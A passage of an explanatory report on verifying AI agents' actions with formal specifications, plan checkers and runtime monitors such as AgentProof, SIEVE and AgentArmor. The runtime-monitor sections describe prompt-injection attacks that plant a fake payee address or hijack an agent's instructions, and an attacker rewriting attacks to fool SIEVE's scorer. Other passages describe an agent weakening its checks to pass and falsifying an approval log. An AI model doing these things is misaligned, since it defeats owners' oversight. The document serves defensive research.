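An agent's rules also have to use names that the checker recognises. Bayat and colleagues left this problem out by using placeholders such as "prop1". *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) included it, and GPT-4o scored 8% without examples and 15% with five. It failed mainly by using the wrong names or inventing new ones.

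GPT-4o is an old model, but the error matters for agents because a monitor can't apply a rule to a tool the rule doesn't name. Requiring the model to choose names from a fixed list stops it from inventing them, but it can still choose the wrong one.

Naming also makes translations hard to score. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), the names in each formula come from the user's request, so a correct formula may use different names from the reference. The paper therefore uses language models to judge whether the meaning matches, and compares their judgements with an expert's.

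### Helping the user spot a mistake

Outside a benchmark there is no reference formula to compare a translation against, so most remedies give the user something easier to judge than logic. ClarifySTL, for example, asks the user about vague or missing details before translating into signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about quantities that change over time, such as a vehicle's speed.

Another remedy is to split the requirement into parts. nl2spec, an interactive tool by Cosler and colleagues, shows which words in a sentence produced each part of the formula and lets the user correct one part without rewriting the rest. Bayat and colleagues' results suggest that shorter parts should be easier to translate. But a model might translate every part correctly and still combine them wrongly. In "payments over £1,000 need approval, except to the tax office", it might attach the exception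 to the wrong part.

A third remedy is to translate the formula back into English. Bayat and colleagues do this with fixed rules, which would turn formula B into something like "if eventually pay holds, then eventually approve holds". The wording is clumsy, but the owner can see that it doesn't require approval to come first. A model might smooth it into "payments require approval", which would fit formula A just as well. The user therefore confirms only the fixed-rule version, with a model's explanation as an aid. The reported accuracy figures measure the models' translations before anyone confirms them, so they don't show how many mistakes users would catch.

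*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) tests six models on 15 requirements and asks each model to explain its formula in English. Such an explanation is easier to read, but it may describe the original request instead of the formula the model wrote.

Users can also judge examples. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) describes TiCoder, a system he helped develop at Microsoft Research for code written by AI. It generates several programs from one request, finds an input for which their outputs differ, and asks the user whether a particular output is right. If the request is to remove duplicates from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one program may return 1, 2, 3, 4 and another 1, 3, 4. TiCoder then eliminates the programs that are inconsistent with the user's answer.

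In a study of 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of correct judgements about AI-written code from 40% to 84% and reduced mental effort. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but the method would suit agent rules too. Asking whether the agent may pay first and get approval afterwards would show whether the owner meant formula A or formula B, while asking about approval followed by payment would not, because both formulas allow it. The method relies on disagreement between candidates, so if they all contain the same mistake, the user never gets the question that would reveal it.

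Software can also test a specification before anyone writes the program it describes. Lahiri recommends checking that the specification accepts known correct results, then altering those results and counting how many of the altered versions it rejects. He calls these two properties soundness and completeness, roughly the reverse of what the terms mean for a checking method. Formula B correctly accepts "approve, then pay", but it also accepts the plan when the test swaps the two steps, which reveals the mistake.

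This kind of test found a flaw in a specification that experts had rated "strong". The specification was for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats, but it didn't require the result to include all the shared elements, so an empty list always satisfied it. The same evaluation found three specifications that people had mislabelled and two that contradicted themselves because of copying errors.

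These tests are most useful if the agent can't rewrite the specification to pass them. *Specula* (2026), which uses coding agents to write formal models of existing software, warns that an agent rewarded for passing a check may weaken the rules until it passes.

### A specification written almost in English

*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proposes making the specification itself readable instead of showing users a translation or examples. Its system, Astrogator, checks scripts for Ansible, a tool administrators use to set up and manage servers. If a user asks to move a file from one folder to another, the formal query reads "move file from remote" followed by the first location, then "to remote" and the second. "Remote" specifies that both locations are on the managed server, not the administrator's own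 machine.

The query language leaves out details that users may not know. For example, a user can ask to install numpy, a Python library, and a hand-built knowledge base supplies the package name for each operating system. Astrogator converts the query and the script into a common notation for changes to a computer's state, works out what each would do, and compares the results. A correct script may do more than the query specifies, such as creating a missing folder, so Astrogator lists these extra actions and any assumptions for the user to review.

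Councilman and colleagues describe the remaining gap in terms of sets. Let U be the programs the user would accept and ⟦s⟧ the programs that satisfy the query s. Because a query leaves out some of what the user wants, ⟦s⟧ usually contains all of U and some unwanted programs. Astrogator can check whether a program is in ⟦s⟧, but only the user can judge whether it is in U. She can use the list of assumptions to decide what to check.

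To test the verifier, the researchers had six models each write ten scripts for each of 21 tasks. Of the 1,260 scripts, 334 worked. Astrogator accepted 277 of the working scripts (83%) and rejected 856 of the 926 faulty ones (92%).

Of the 70 faulty scripts that Astrogator accepted, 49 were for a single file-copying task. Those scripts copied the file from the administrator's machine instead of from the server. Astrogator accepted them because they would work if the two files matched. It listed that assumption, but the experiment had no user to reject it. Seven other scripts overwrote a file or restarted a machine every time, although the task was to do so only when necessary. Each query specified what to do when the condition was true but not when it was false.

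About 80% of the accepted scripts worked, compared with 27% of all the scripts. GPT-4 and five fairly small open-weight models wrote them. If a better model wrote scripts that worked 90% of the time and Astrogator's error rates stayed the same, about 99% of accepted scripts would work. But more than 60% of the rejected scripts would also work, so reviewers would spend much of their time on false alarms.

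The researchers wrote the formal queries by hand and didn't test them on users. Their results therefore show how well the verifier works when the query is right, but not whether a model can write the right query or whether an administrator would notice a wrong one. The researchers expect the approach to suit specialised languages better than general ones such as Python, where a readable query would have to either limit what users can ask for or include low-level details.

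### How much to specify

A complete specification is often unnecessary. Lahiri uses the term "intent formalization" for turning an informal request into specifications that software can check, and he describes a range of options for code.

| Type of specification | What it contains | What software does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Example inputs with the expected outputs | Runs the program on those examples |
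| Code contracts | Conditions written in an ordinary programming language | Checks them each time the program runs |
| Logical contracts | Conditions in a language built for verification, such as Dafny | Tries to prove them for every possible input |
| Domain-specific language | A complete description in a specialised notation | Generates a program that matches it |

A team can start with a few tests where a request is ambiguous and specify more where failure would be serious. There is some evidence for both approaches. TiCoder's tests helped developers judge code, and 3DGen, which uses fuller specifications, has produced verified programs for reading 20 standard network formats. Conditions written by language models, which fall between the two, caught one in eight real bugs in a collection from large Java projects. Lahiri acknowledges that most of this research uses benchmark problems, and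 much of it is his own work with colleagues.

His main claim is that validating specifications is the bottleneck, because only the user can say whether a specification is correct. Councilman and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. The argument is convincing for what the user wants, but requests also refer to things that other people define, such as company policies, laws and technical standards. The user may not know the current definition, but software can look it up. Astrogator's knowledge base already does this for package names.

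### A health-claims query with three misreadings

In August 2026, Thoughtworks gave an example from a healthcare analytics platform it was working with. A clinical reviewer asked an agent for hospital readmission rates since January 2024. She wanted the rates for patients with congestive heart failure (CHF) who were enrolled in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to the US government's Original Medicare health insurance. The agent wrote a valid database query, which ran and returned a plausible number.

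The reviewer found three mistakes that the platform's automated evaluation had missed. The agent had included members of Original Medicare, used an outdated list of diagnosis codes that left out newer CHF codes, and started the period a year too early. This is the consultancy's own account, published to support its method for making agents reliable. It gives no figures on how often such errors occur or how many the method prevents.

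Typed intent could have exposed each mistake, but only with the right field.

| Mistake | Field that would expose it | Field that would not |
|---|---|---|
| Included Original Medicare | Plan type, with a separate value for each kind of plan | Insurance programme, with the value "Medicare" |
| Used outdated diagnosis codes | Version of the code list, checked against the approved version | Diagnosis, with the value "CHF" |
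| Started a year early | Start date, checked against the request | Start date, checked only for a valid format |

The plan-type field would have helped little by itself, because the platform's data descriptions didn't distinguish the two kinds of plan. Trying to define the field would have revealed this gap before anyone ran a query, and engineers would then have had to add the distinction to the data.

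The reviewer could confirm "Diagnosis: CHF" without knowing which codes it covered. To catch a mistake in the list of codes, software would have to compare it with the version approved by the US agency that runs Medicare. Thoughtworks proposes blocking the affected data when the two don't match.

The reviewer would probably have caught the third mistake if shown the start date, and a program could also have compared that date with the one in her request. Even a correct start date is ambiguous, because "since January 2024" could refer to the diagnosis or to the readmission. The record would need to identify which event the date applies to.

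Even if the record is correct, the agent could drop one of the conditions when it writes the database query. Thoughtworks therefore also recommends checking that the code keeps the plan type, diagnosis and dates from the approved request, and testing the query's results on representative data.

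## Checking a whole plan before the agent acts

Once the user has confirmed a rule, software can check the agent's plan against it. If the agent writes down its whole plan before it starts, the software can find a forbidden fourth step before the first step runs, when there is nothing to undo. The checking procedure has five steps.

1. Obtain the complete plan in a form that software can analyse. This can be a program, or a graph whose nodes are steps and whose arrows show which step may follow which.
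2. State the rules in a formal notation.
3. Run the checker, which looks for a path through the plan that breaks a rule.
4. If it finds one, give that path (the counterexample) to the model and ask for a corrected plan.
5. Execute the plan only if the checker finds no violation, and execute exactly the version it checked.

The last condition is easy to break. If the checker approves a translation of the plan and the agent then follows the original, any mistake in the translation invalidates the approval.

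### Finding the path that skips approval

Suppose the model plans the plumbing payment as a workflow of five steps: read the invoice (Read), check the amount (Check), get the owner's approval (Approve), send the money (Pay) and file the receipt (File). An arrow leads from each step to the next, and the model has added a shortcut from Check straight to Pay for invoices under £100. The owner's rule is that no payment goes out before she approves it.

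The checker turns the rule into an automaton, a simple machine that changes state as it reads events. It starts in the state Waiting. From there, an approval moves it to Approved, a payment moves it to Violated, and any other event leaves it in Waiting. Once it reaches Approved or Violated, it stays there.

The checker then walks through the workflow and the automaton together. At Check the workflow splits, so it follows both arrows.

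| Workflow step | Automaton on arrival | Automaton after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Waiting | Waiting |
| Check | Waiting | Waiting |
| Approve | Waiting | Approved |
| Pay, reached from Check | Waiting | Violated |
| Pay, reached from Approve | Approved | Approved |
| File, after an approved payment | Approved | Approved |

The fourth row contains the violation, and the path to it, Read → Check → Pay, is the counterexample. Pay appears twice because the checker records pairs of step and state. A search that visited each step only once might reach Pay through Approve, find no violation, and miss the path that skips Approve.

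If the model deletes the shortcut, the search finds five pairs and no violations, and the agent may start. If the owner wants small invoices to go through without her, she has to change the rule herself.

In the graph, reaching Approve counts as getting approval. A real workflow also needs an arrow for refusal, and the graph can't show whether the code behind the step follows that arrow when the owner says no.

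### AgentProof and its 18 workflows

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) automates this search for workflows built with the agent frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK. These frameworks already hold a workflow as a graph or something close to one, so the tool can extract the graph directly. With a general model checker, a developer would have to rewrite the workflow in the checker's language, which takes about 60 lines for an eight-step email-sorting workflow.

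AgentProof checks for broken ordering rules and for structural defects such as dead ends. In the email workflow, a developer might add a step that drafts replies to normal-priority messages but forget to connect it to the step that sends replies. Replies to urgent messages would still go out, but the other replies would never be sent, and no error would appear. Testing would miss this unless somebody tried a normal-priority message.

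The AgentProof paper reports that 27% of workflows had structural defects, 55% failed a human-approval rule, and checking took under a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. However, the researchers wrote all 18 workflows and deliberately included common defects, so the percentages describe their test set, not the agents that companies run. AgentProof found all the structural defects they had planted, which were in five workflows.

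Not all ten workflows that failed the approval rule are clear violations, because low-risk work may not need a person's approval. The paper counts one of the ten as a false alarm and gives a precision of 75%, which implies three clear violations and six arguable ones. The rule is also weak because it only requires a human step somewhere in the workflow, so the plumbing workflow would pass despite its shortcut. A stricter optional check would catch the shortcut by removing the human steps from the graph and testing whether the agent can still reach a sensitive tool.

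The speed figure of 105 milliseconds at 5,000 nodes is for structural checks on artificial graphs. The 18 workflows have only 5 to 12 nodes each, and the largest search for a broken ordering rule covered 24 pairs. Dantas and colleagues give their lowest certainty rating to the claim that this kind of check finds defects in under a second, because the claim rests on one small study.

One result suggests that the search finds problems testing misses. Xavier and colleagues generated 180 random runs of the workflows, and none exposed a missing review after an email draft, but the search flagged it. However, the search follows every arrow, including those that run-time conditions would never allow, and the researchers haven't measured how many false alarms this causes.

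AgentProof's ordering rules are less convincing. All 15 fit its notation, but the same team designed both, and the notation cannot refer to earlier events. The rule meant to require approval for a software deployment actually requires approval after the deployment, which is the same flaw as in formula B in the previous section. As the paper defines the automaton, it enters its violation state only if a second deployment comes before any approval, so a single deployment that nobody ever approves would pass.

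The extracted graph can also be wrong. In LangGraph workflows, AgentProof identifies a human step by the word "human" in its name. It would treat "manager_sign_off" as a model's step and raise a false alarm. Worse, a step called "human_readable_summary" would presumably count as a person's approval, so a workflow that no person approves could pass the check.

### Meijer's proposal: no action without a proof

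AgentProof suits workflows that a developer writes once and runs many times. In *Guardians of the Agents*, the computer scientist Erik Meijer wants the same kind of check for every new request. The agent must write a program for the task and a proof that the program is safe, and it may not act until a checker has accepted the proof. Java and .NET already verify properties of compiled code, such as memory safety, in a similar way before running it.

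Meijer argues for treating an agent as unsafe until a proof shows it is safe, because he finds the alternatives too weak. Evaluations, like other tests, can miss harmful behaviour, and a model's behaviour varies from run to run. Audits of an agent's logs come after the damage. Users who have to consent to every action soon click "Allow" without reading. Monitors that stop a bad action as it happens can leave a task half finished.

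The last point is weak in Meijer's own example, where a monitor stops an agent from sending private email to an outsider. He objects that the agent has already read the mail by then, but the user had asked it to. The objection is stronger when stopping halfway does harm, for instance after money has left one account but before it has reached another.

His procedure, "generate, verify, then execute", works as follows for the request "Can you fetch and summarize my emails?"

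1. The model writes a workflow in a restricted format, using only tools from a fixed list. It hasn't seen any email yet, so the workflow refers to the messages by a variable name.
2. A checker tests the workflow against the security policy. One such policy forbids any flow of data from the mailbox to the body of an email addressed outside the company.
3. If the workflow passes, an interpreter runs it. Otherwise nothing happens.

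A malicious email can't add a step, because the model finishes writing the program before the agent reads any mail. Instructions planted in a tool's description can still lead the model to write a step that forwards the mail, but the checker finds the forbidden flow and rejects the program.

Planted text can still affect the values that pass through an approved program, such as an account number that the program extracts from an invoice. Preventing this requires another rule about where the value comes from.

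Meijer says his scheme removes the need to trust the model or anything it produces, but the user still has to trust the checker, the interpreter, the policy and the descriptions of what each tool does. His summarising tool is itself a language model, and he relies on conventional guardrails for it. He also mentions proofs written by the agent, but his worked examples use an arrangement that is easier to build, in which the model writes only the workflow and standard analysis tools or theorem provers would check it.

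Another of his examples shows how much depends on the descriptions. A user asks an agent to delete foo.txt and bar.txt, and the model writes a shorter program that deletes "*.txt", meaning every text file. This program is correct if the specification requires only that the two files be gone afterwards. Meijer's remedy is a frame condition, a statement of what must stay the same. For a delete tool that takes a pattern, the condition is that files not matching the pattern remain.

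However, he adds the condition only to the tool and wrongly concludes that the "*.txt" version now fails. Deleting every text file still removes foo.txt and bar.txt, so it meets the specification of the whole program. The program needs its own frame condition, that every file except those two remains. The tool's condition then lets a checker prove that a correct program satisfies the program's condition.

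Meijer reports no evaluation. He acknowledges that nobody has formally measured how writing a whole plan first affects an agent's usefulness, although he sees strong indications that it helps models reason. He argues well for the design but does not show how many useful requests it would refuse or mishandle.

### When a model translates the plan for the checker

Meijer's checker reads the program that will run. If the plan is in ordinary English, a language model must first translate it into a form a checker can read. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a simplified version of PlanBench, a benchmark of planning problems. A language model translated each plan into a system of states and transitions, and its goal into temporal logic. NuSMV, a model checker, then checked whether the plan reached the goal.

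The method had an F1 score of 96.3% with GPT-5 as the translator. F1 combines precision (the share of accepted plans that were valid) with recall (the share of valid plans that were accepted). The score excludes the 6.9% of cases in which the translation didn't yield a usable answer. In the same paper, each model also judged the plans directly, without a checker.

| Method | Accuracy where there was an answer | No answer | F1 |
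|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with the model checker | 95.9% | 6.9% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5 alone | 99.6% | 0% | 99.7% |
| GPT-4o with the model checker | 52.1% | 34.6% | 51.5% |
| GPT-4o alone | 80.4% | 0% | 80.0% |

If missing answers count as mistakes, GPT-5 with the checker judged about 89% of the plans correctly, while GPT-5 alone judged 99.6% correctly in a third of the time. The 96.3% figure is therefore a poor argument for adding a model checker to this task.

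A direct judgement carries no formal guarantee, as Ramani and colleagues stress, but NuSMV's guarantee covers only the systems that GPT-5 wrote. The researchers didn't systematically check whether those systems matched the plans, and they found some that passed without fully reflecting the plan's intent. The checker might do better than the model alone on longer problems, where a model loses track of the state, but this experiment doesn't test that.

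Users can help check that their rules have been translated correctly. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) presents a planning assistant for people with no training in logic. GPT-4 drafts a plan and translates the user's rules into temporal logic. The system then translates the rules back into English for the user to confirm, and lets the user set how strictly each should apply. A model checker compares the plan with the rules, and the system reports any violations to both the user and GPT-4, which tries again.

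One test scenario is a version of the wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle. A counsellor must escort three family members to another room, one at a time, without leaving either of two quarrelling pairs alone together. A plan that starts with the wrong person breaks a rule on the first trip, and the checker can identify when this happens.

In a study with 12 people, VeriPlan improved users' ratings of plan quality, usability and their own satisfaction. Letting users control the rules made the assistant stricter, while letting them control how strictly the rules applied left more room for creative plans. These ratings are useful evidence about whether people will tolerate formal checking, but they don't show how many faulty plans the system would let through in ordinary use.

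### Whether passing the check makes a workflow better

Most work on plan checking measures only whether a plan follows a rule, not whether it does the job well. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether workflows that pass verification also solve more problems. Its library for the proof assistant Lean gives each step preconditions and postconditions, and Lean checks that earlier steps establish what later steps need. For example, a step that tests a bug fix needs the details of that fix. If the step runs without access to the earlier conversation and no earlier step saved those details, the workflow fails.

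The proof makes the large assumption that a model given the right information at the start of a step can produce the right result. A workflow that passes is therefore internally consistent, but the bug fix may still fail.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 40 candidate workflows, and a model annotated their steps with conditions. The researchers used two benchmarks, 50 hard software problems from SWE-bench Verified and 100 multiple-choice questions about AI research papers. For each benchmark, they picked three passing and three failing workflows at random and ran them with five other models. The reported 11.94% advantage for passing workflows is in percentage points, averaged over the two benchmarks. The passing workflows solved about a third more tasks than the failing ones.

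| Comparison | Lower score | Higher score | Points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing and passing workflows, software | 43.5% | 58.3% | 14.8 | 34% |
| Failing and passing workflows, papers | 27.5% | 36.6% | 9.1 | 33% |
| One software workflow before and after repair, GPT-5.2 | 52% | 62% | 10 | 19% |
| The same software workflow, GLM-5 | 48% | 60% | 12 | 25% |
| One paper workflow before and after repair, GLM-5 | 22% | 43% | 21 | 95% |
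| Before and after LeanEvolve, software | 56.9% | 64.4% | 7.5 | 13% |

The first two rows show only a correlation between passing the check and better results. The passing workflows also tended to have better retry loops and more precise variables, and with three workflows in each group, one unusually bad workflow can change the average a lot. Some of the conditions amount to design advice, such as a rule that the agent should judge each answer option independently. Of the 40 workflows written for the paper questions, 21 failed the full check, but only 8 failed after the researchers removed the rules about the workflow as a whole.

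The repairs in the next three rows are better evidence of cause. In the software workflow, the check had found that steps couldn't see earlier work, so the researchers gave them access to the conversation and changed nothing else that they report. The workflow then passed the check and solved more problems. The paper workflow had not passed its reasons to the step that chose the final answer, and doing so nearly doubled its score. But this evidence comes from only two workflows, and a 10-point gain on 50 problems is only five more problems solved.

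The gain came from the repair, which anyone who spotted the defect could have made without a proof. But a reviewer that takes less work than a proof might have missed the defect. When GPT-5.5 rated the same software workflows, it scored the three that passed 2, 0 and 8, and the three that failed 4, 5 and 8. It did better on the workflows for paper questions.

The annotations were fairly reliable. The researchers checked all 1,460 conditions in the 12 workflows by hand and found 36 mistakes, none of which changed a verdict.

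LeanEvolve, the revision method in the last row, starts from a passing workflow that has failed on a particular problem. It locates the step that went wrong, has a model rewrite that step, and runs the new workflow on the same problem. The 7.47% is also in percentage points, and it counts problems solved on a further attempt, after the method has received the software test results. A plain second try might also have solved some of those problems, but Wang and colleagues don't report that comparison.

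For the paper questions, which give no such feedback, they did compare LeanEvolve with revision by a model alone. On 20 questions that were not solved at first, using the formal diagnosis raised the share solved by about 7 percentage points on average, or one or two extra questions.

### Plans that the agent makes up as it goes

In Dantas and colleagues' review, most of the 15 studies that check a plan before execution require a finite workflow fixed beforehand. Many useful agents don't have one. A coding agent, for example, decides which file to open after reading an error message.

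A developer could still draw such an agent as a graph, with one node where the model chooses a tool and arrows to every tool and back. The checker would report that the agent can pay before approval, because nothing in the graph prevents it. This result is correct but of little use, because the checker would report similar violations for nearly every rule about order. The developer has to either add a gate to the graph that blocks payment without approval or check each action at run time.

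The number of states is another obstacle. The plumbing example had at most 15 pairs of step and state. If the workflow handles ten invoices and the checker has to track which ones have been paid, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible records for each pair, which makes 15,360 combinations. With twenty invoices there are nearly 16 million. Model checkers have ways to avoid listing every state, but the same problem returns in larger workflows. Another common shortcut is to search only for violations within a set number of steps, which leaves anything later unchecked.

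Dantas and colleagues say existing verified systems can handle 5 to 30 actions, while a software task may take hundreds. AgentProof's 5,000-node graphs don't contradict this, because they record which steps may follow which and leave out the data. Lean4Agent handles long software tasks by grouping tool calls into workflows that average about 14 annotated steps. Each step may contain a long series of tool calls that the proof doesn't cover, so Lean4Agent can't check a rule about a particular call within a step.

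One reply is to check only the parts of the plan that matter. An agent could investigate a late delivery freely but have to submit a complete plan for the refund. That check still has to start from the right facts. If the automaton from the plumbing example were still in the Approved state after the first invoice, it would let a second invoice through without approval. Approvals therefore need to name the invoice they cover, and the checker needs a reliable record of what has already happened. Dantas and colleagues consider partial verification promising but find no demonstration of it at scale.

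An agent can also plan again when circumstances change, and submit the new plan for checking. Xavier and colleagues recommend checking again whenever an agent's workflow changes during a run. The new plan must account for what the agent has already done, which may include paying someone or deleting a file. According to Dantas and colleagues, existing systems can at best replace a single forbidden action with a permitted one, and none produces a longer alternative that is sure to obey the rules.

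*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for a fixed plan by verifying the policy for checking the agent's actions. A model takes a safety request in English and a description of the agent, and writes a policy as a small Python program, along with the conditions the policy must meet. The system asks the user about ambiguities, or picks the most likely reading if there is no user, and runs tests. A program verifier called Nagini then tries to prove that the policy meets its conditions. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and tries again, up to a set limit.

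The system checks each action against the finished policy before the agent takes it. If an action breaks the policy, the developer can have the system end the task, block the action, withhold the tool's result, or tell the agent which rule it broke and ask for a new plan. The proof is about the policy rather than the plan, so the agent is free to improvise.

But the policy needs inputs, and in Miculicich and colleagues' experiments a language model supplied them. In one of their benchmarks, an agent answers questions about intensive-care patients, and different staff roles are allowed to see different databases. Even if the policy is proven to deny a role access to a forbidden database, it will apply the wrong role's rules if the model extracts the wrong role from the conversation.

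## Checking each action while the agent runs

An agent that plans as it goes has no finished plan to check, but it still has to propose each tool call before the call runs. A runtime monitor checks each proposed call and can stop an action that an earlier check missed.

### Allow, block, ask or substitute

Suppose the office agent proposes to pay Harlow Plumbing £480. The program that runs the agent holds the call back and passes it to the monitor. The monitor compares the call with the typed intent, standing rules such as the owner's approval rule, and a log of the agent's earlier actions.

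If the log contains the owner's approval for this invoice, the monitor allows the payment. If not, it can request her approval. If the payee differs from the one in the intent, the monitor can block the call and return a message to the agent. It can also substitute a safer action, such as saving the payment as a draft. Agent-C, covered in the next section, substitutes permitted calls for forbidden ones. The result goes into the log, and the agent proposes its next call.

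These checks depend on every tool call going through the monitor. The agent also must not be able to edit the log, or it could record an approval the owner never gave.

### What a monitor can't know about later steps

A monitor checks each proposed action against the agent's history, so it can enforce "no payment before approval" by blocking any payment that hasn't been approved. It can't enforce "every payment gets a receipt" in the same way, because no single action breaks this rule while the agent might still file the receipt later. The monitor can refuse to let the agent declare the task finished without a receipt, but that doesn't help if the agent crashes or runs out of turns.

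Permitted actions can also lead to a dead end. Suppose the agent emails Harlow to promise payment today, which no rule forbids, and the owner then refuses to approve the invoice. The monitor correctly blocks the payment, but the firm has already made a promise it won't keep. A checker with the whole plan could have found this sequence of events in advance. Dantas and colleagues rate runtime monitoring as the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but note that its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences.

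### Rules with triggers

The simplest monitor applies rules written in advance. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for such rules. Each rule specifies an event that triggers it, the conditions to check and the response. In one example, a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to her son Bob. The rule triggers on any transfer and checks whether the recipient is a verified family member. If he isn't, it asks her to confirm the transfer.

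A rule can also stop the task, run a fixed action, or have the model re-examine its plan. Re-examination gives the weakest protection because the model that proposed the action still decides whether to take it.

The researchers tested AgentSpec on a simulated household robot, with and without rules. Without rules, the robot carried out hazardous instructions in nine of ten categories, including 79% of the time in the worst category. With rules, it carried out none, but the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking the rules' conditions took one to three milliseconds, while an average robot run took about 10 seconds. A rule that asks the user a question also has to wait for the answer.

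The zeros are weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks. A single rule covers 96 of the 250 hazardous tasks. It stops the robot from pouring liquid onto anything that isn't on a list of objects that may get wet.

The paper also reports that AgentSpec caught over 90% of unsafe code. In its tests, the coding agent tried to run 422 programs and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's code didn't contain the flaw the test had asked for. The researchers inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 harmless and let them run. In ordinary use, those 58 flags would have been unnecessary interruptions.

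Having a model write the rules saves work, but the rules miss some unsafe actions and block some safe ones. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 caught 87% of risky programs and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios, whereas the hand-written rules prevented them in all eight. For the robot, the model-written rules had 96% precision and 71% recall. One rule banned pouring altogether, which would stop the robot from watering a plant.

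### A plan derived from the request

*RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026) instead derives the rules from the user's request. One model turns the request into a goal in Prolog, a logic programming language. Another model breaks the goal into steps with preconditions and postconditions. The monitor keeps a list of the postconditions established so far and allows a step only when its precondition is on the list.

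The paper's example is the request "Transfer $500 to Alice if my balance exceeds $1000." The plan is to check the balance and then transfer the money, and the transfer requires a known balance. If the agent tries to transfer first, the monitor blocks the call and returns an instruction to check the balance. After the agent checks it, the monitor prompts the user to confirm the transfer.

However, the published plan mistakenly requires only that the balance be known, not that it exceed $1000. The formal goal includes the $1000 condition, but the model omits it when writing the steps. With a balance of $600, the monitor would pass the transfer on for confirmation, and only the user could catch the error. The monitor also records a step's postcondition as met when it approves the action, without checking that the tool achieved it.

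The test used 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates the tools. RefineAct had a safety failure on 39% of tasks, compared with 77% for the same kind of agent without verification. Average helpfulness rose from 1.0 to 1.9 on a scale of 0 to 3, and the average time per task rose from 33.7 to 53.8 seconds.

Of the 1,081 actions the agent proposed, the monitor approved about half outright, sent 27% back for revision, required confirmation for 21%, and rejected ten as too dangerous. After a request for revision, the agent produced an acceptable action within three attempts 68% of the time (95% for software tasks, 51% for smart-home devices and robots). If all the attempts failed, the agent could carry out its last proposal anyway, unless that proposal was to declare the task finished.

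It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from checking. A reasoning model wrote the plan, and the agent received parts of it through the monitor's messages, so some of the gain may have come from better planning. The paper also lists the agent's model as o1 in one place and GPT-4o-mini in another. The system seems to have supplied the users' confirmations itself, so the results don't show what real users would have approved.

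### Fixing the source of each value

Neither design reliably catches a permitted action that uses a value planted by an attacker. *SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by deciding, before the agent reads any outside data, where each value may come from. A model turns the user's request and the list of tools into an "Intent Graph" of expected calls. For each parameter, the graph specifies one of three sources: a fixed value from the request, a named field in an earlier tool's result, or an earlier result as a whole.

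Suppose the owner writes, "Email the March receipt to Harlow Plumbing." The graph's steps are to look up Harlow in the owner's contacts, find the receipt and send the email. The agent does the first two steps, but it also reads an email claiming that Harlow has a new address, and uses that address in its call to send the email.

| Parameter | Permitted source | Expected value | Proposed value | Result |
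|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Email field of the contact record | office@harlow.example | billing@harlow-pay.example | Mismatch |
| Attachment | File field of the receipt search | receipt-march.pdf | receipt-march.pdf | Match |

Ordinary code makes this comparison without a language model. If both values had matched, the email would have gone out at once. Because of the mismatch, the code marks the call as a "deviation". If the graph had given only a whole earlier result, such as a long document, as the source, the code couldn't have determined the expected value and would have marked the call "unresolved".

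SIEVE sends both deviations and unresolved calls to a second stage, which scores them from 0 to 1. It doesn't block a deviation outright, because Harlow may really have changed its address. A language model's judgement of whether the action is necessary for the task makes up 70% of the score. The relevance of the agent's stated reason, the reliability of the source and the riskiness of the tool make up 10% each. SIEVE blocks calls that score 0.5 or less, approves those that score 0.8 or more, and sends the rest to the user.

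Suppose the three smaller parts contribute 0.16 in total. If the model rates the new address 0.2 for necessity, the score is 0.16 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.30, and SIEVE blocks the email. A rating of 0.9 gives a score of 0.79, so SIEVE asks the owner. A rating of 1.0 gives 0.86, and the email goes to the new address. The exact comparison finds the mismatch, but the model's rating largely determines what happens next, and an attacker might manipulate the model. If addresses must always come from the contact record, a developer should block every mismatch and let only the user make an exception.

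SIEVE sharply reduced successful attacks, and the agent still completed almost as many ordinary tasks. On AgentLure, a benchmark of attacks disguised as material the task needs, 33.1% of 320 attacks succeeded without a defence and 5.9% with SIEVE. The agent completed 97.5% of ordinary tasks with SIEVE, compared with 100% without a defence. IPIGuard, which holds the agent to a graph of tool calls prepared in advance, let through 2.8% of attacks, but the agent completed only 42.5% of ordinary tasks. On AgentDojo, SIEVE lowered attack success from 12.0% to 0.3%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 89.7% to 87.6%.

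The defence used about 4,800 of the 17,800 tokens in an average AgentLure task. Sending only doubtful calls to the second stage, instead of every call, reduced model judgements by 43%, and the agent completed just as many tasks. More than half of the checked actions still needed a model's judgement.

The researchers also told a model how SIEVE's scoring works and had it rewrite the attacks, which raised the success rate from 5.9% to 7.5%. The attacker had only one try at each rewrite. In all 19 successful attacks in the original test, the user had told the agent to follow instructions in an email, calendar entry or other source, and the attacker had completely replaced those instructions. SIEVE had no genuine version to compare them against, so it couldn't detect that they were false.

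*AgentArmor* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tracks where data comes from without fixing the expected tool calls in advance. The system, built at ByteDance, turns the record of the agent's run into graphs that show which steps and data influenced each call. It labels the data and tools with security types and checks these types before the next call. For example, it could treat text from a web page as untrusted and reject a payment whose account number came from that page.

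On AgentDojo, AgentArmor reduced the attack success rate to 3% and lowered the task completion rate by about one percentage point. It did better than six of the seven other defences in the comparison, and the exception required retraining the model. However, AgentArmor has to infer many of the links between data and actions. If it misses the link from the web page to the account number, the type check will pass a payment it should reject. The researchers also assume that tools report their results honestly.

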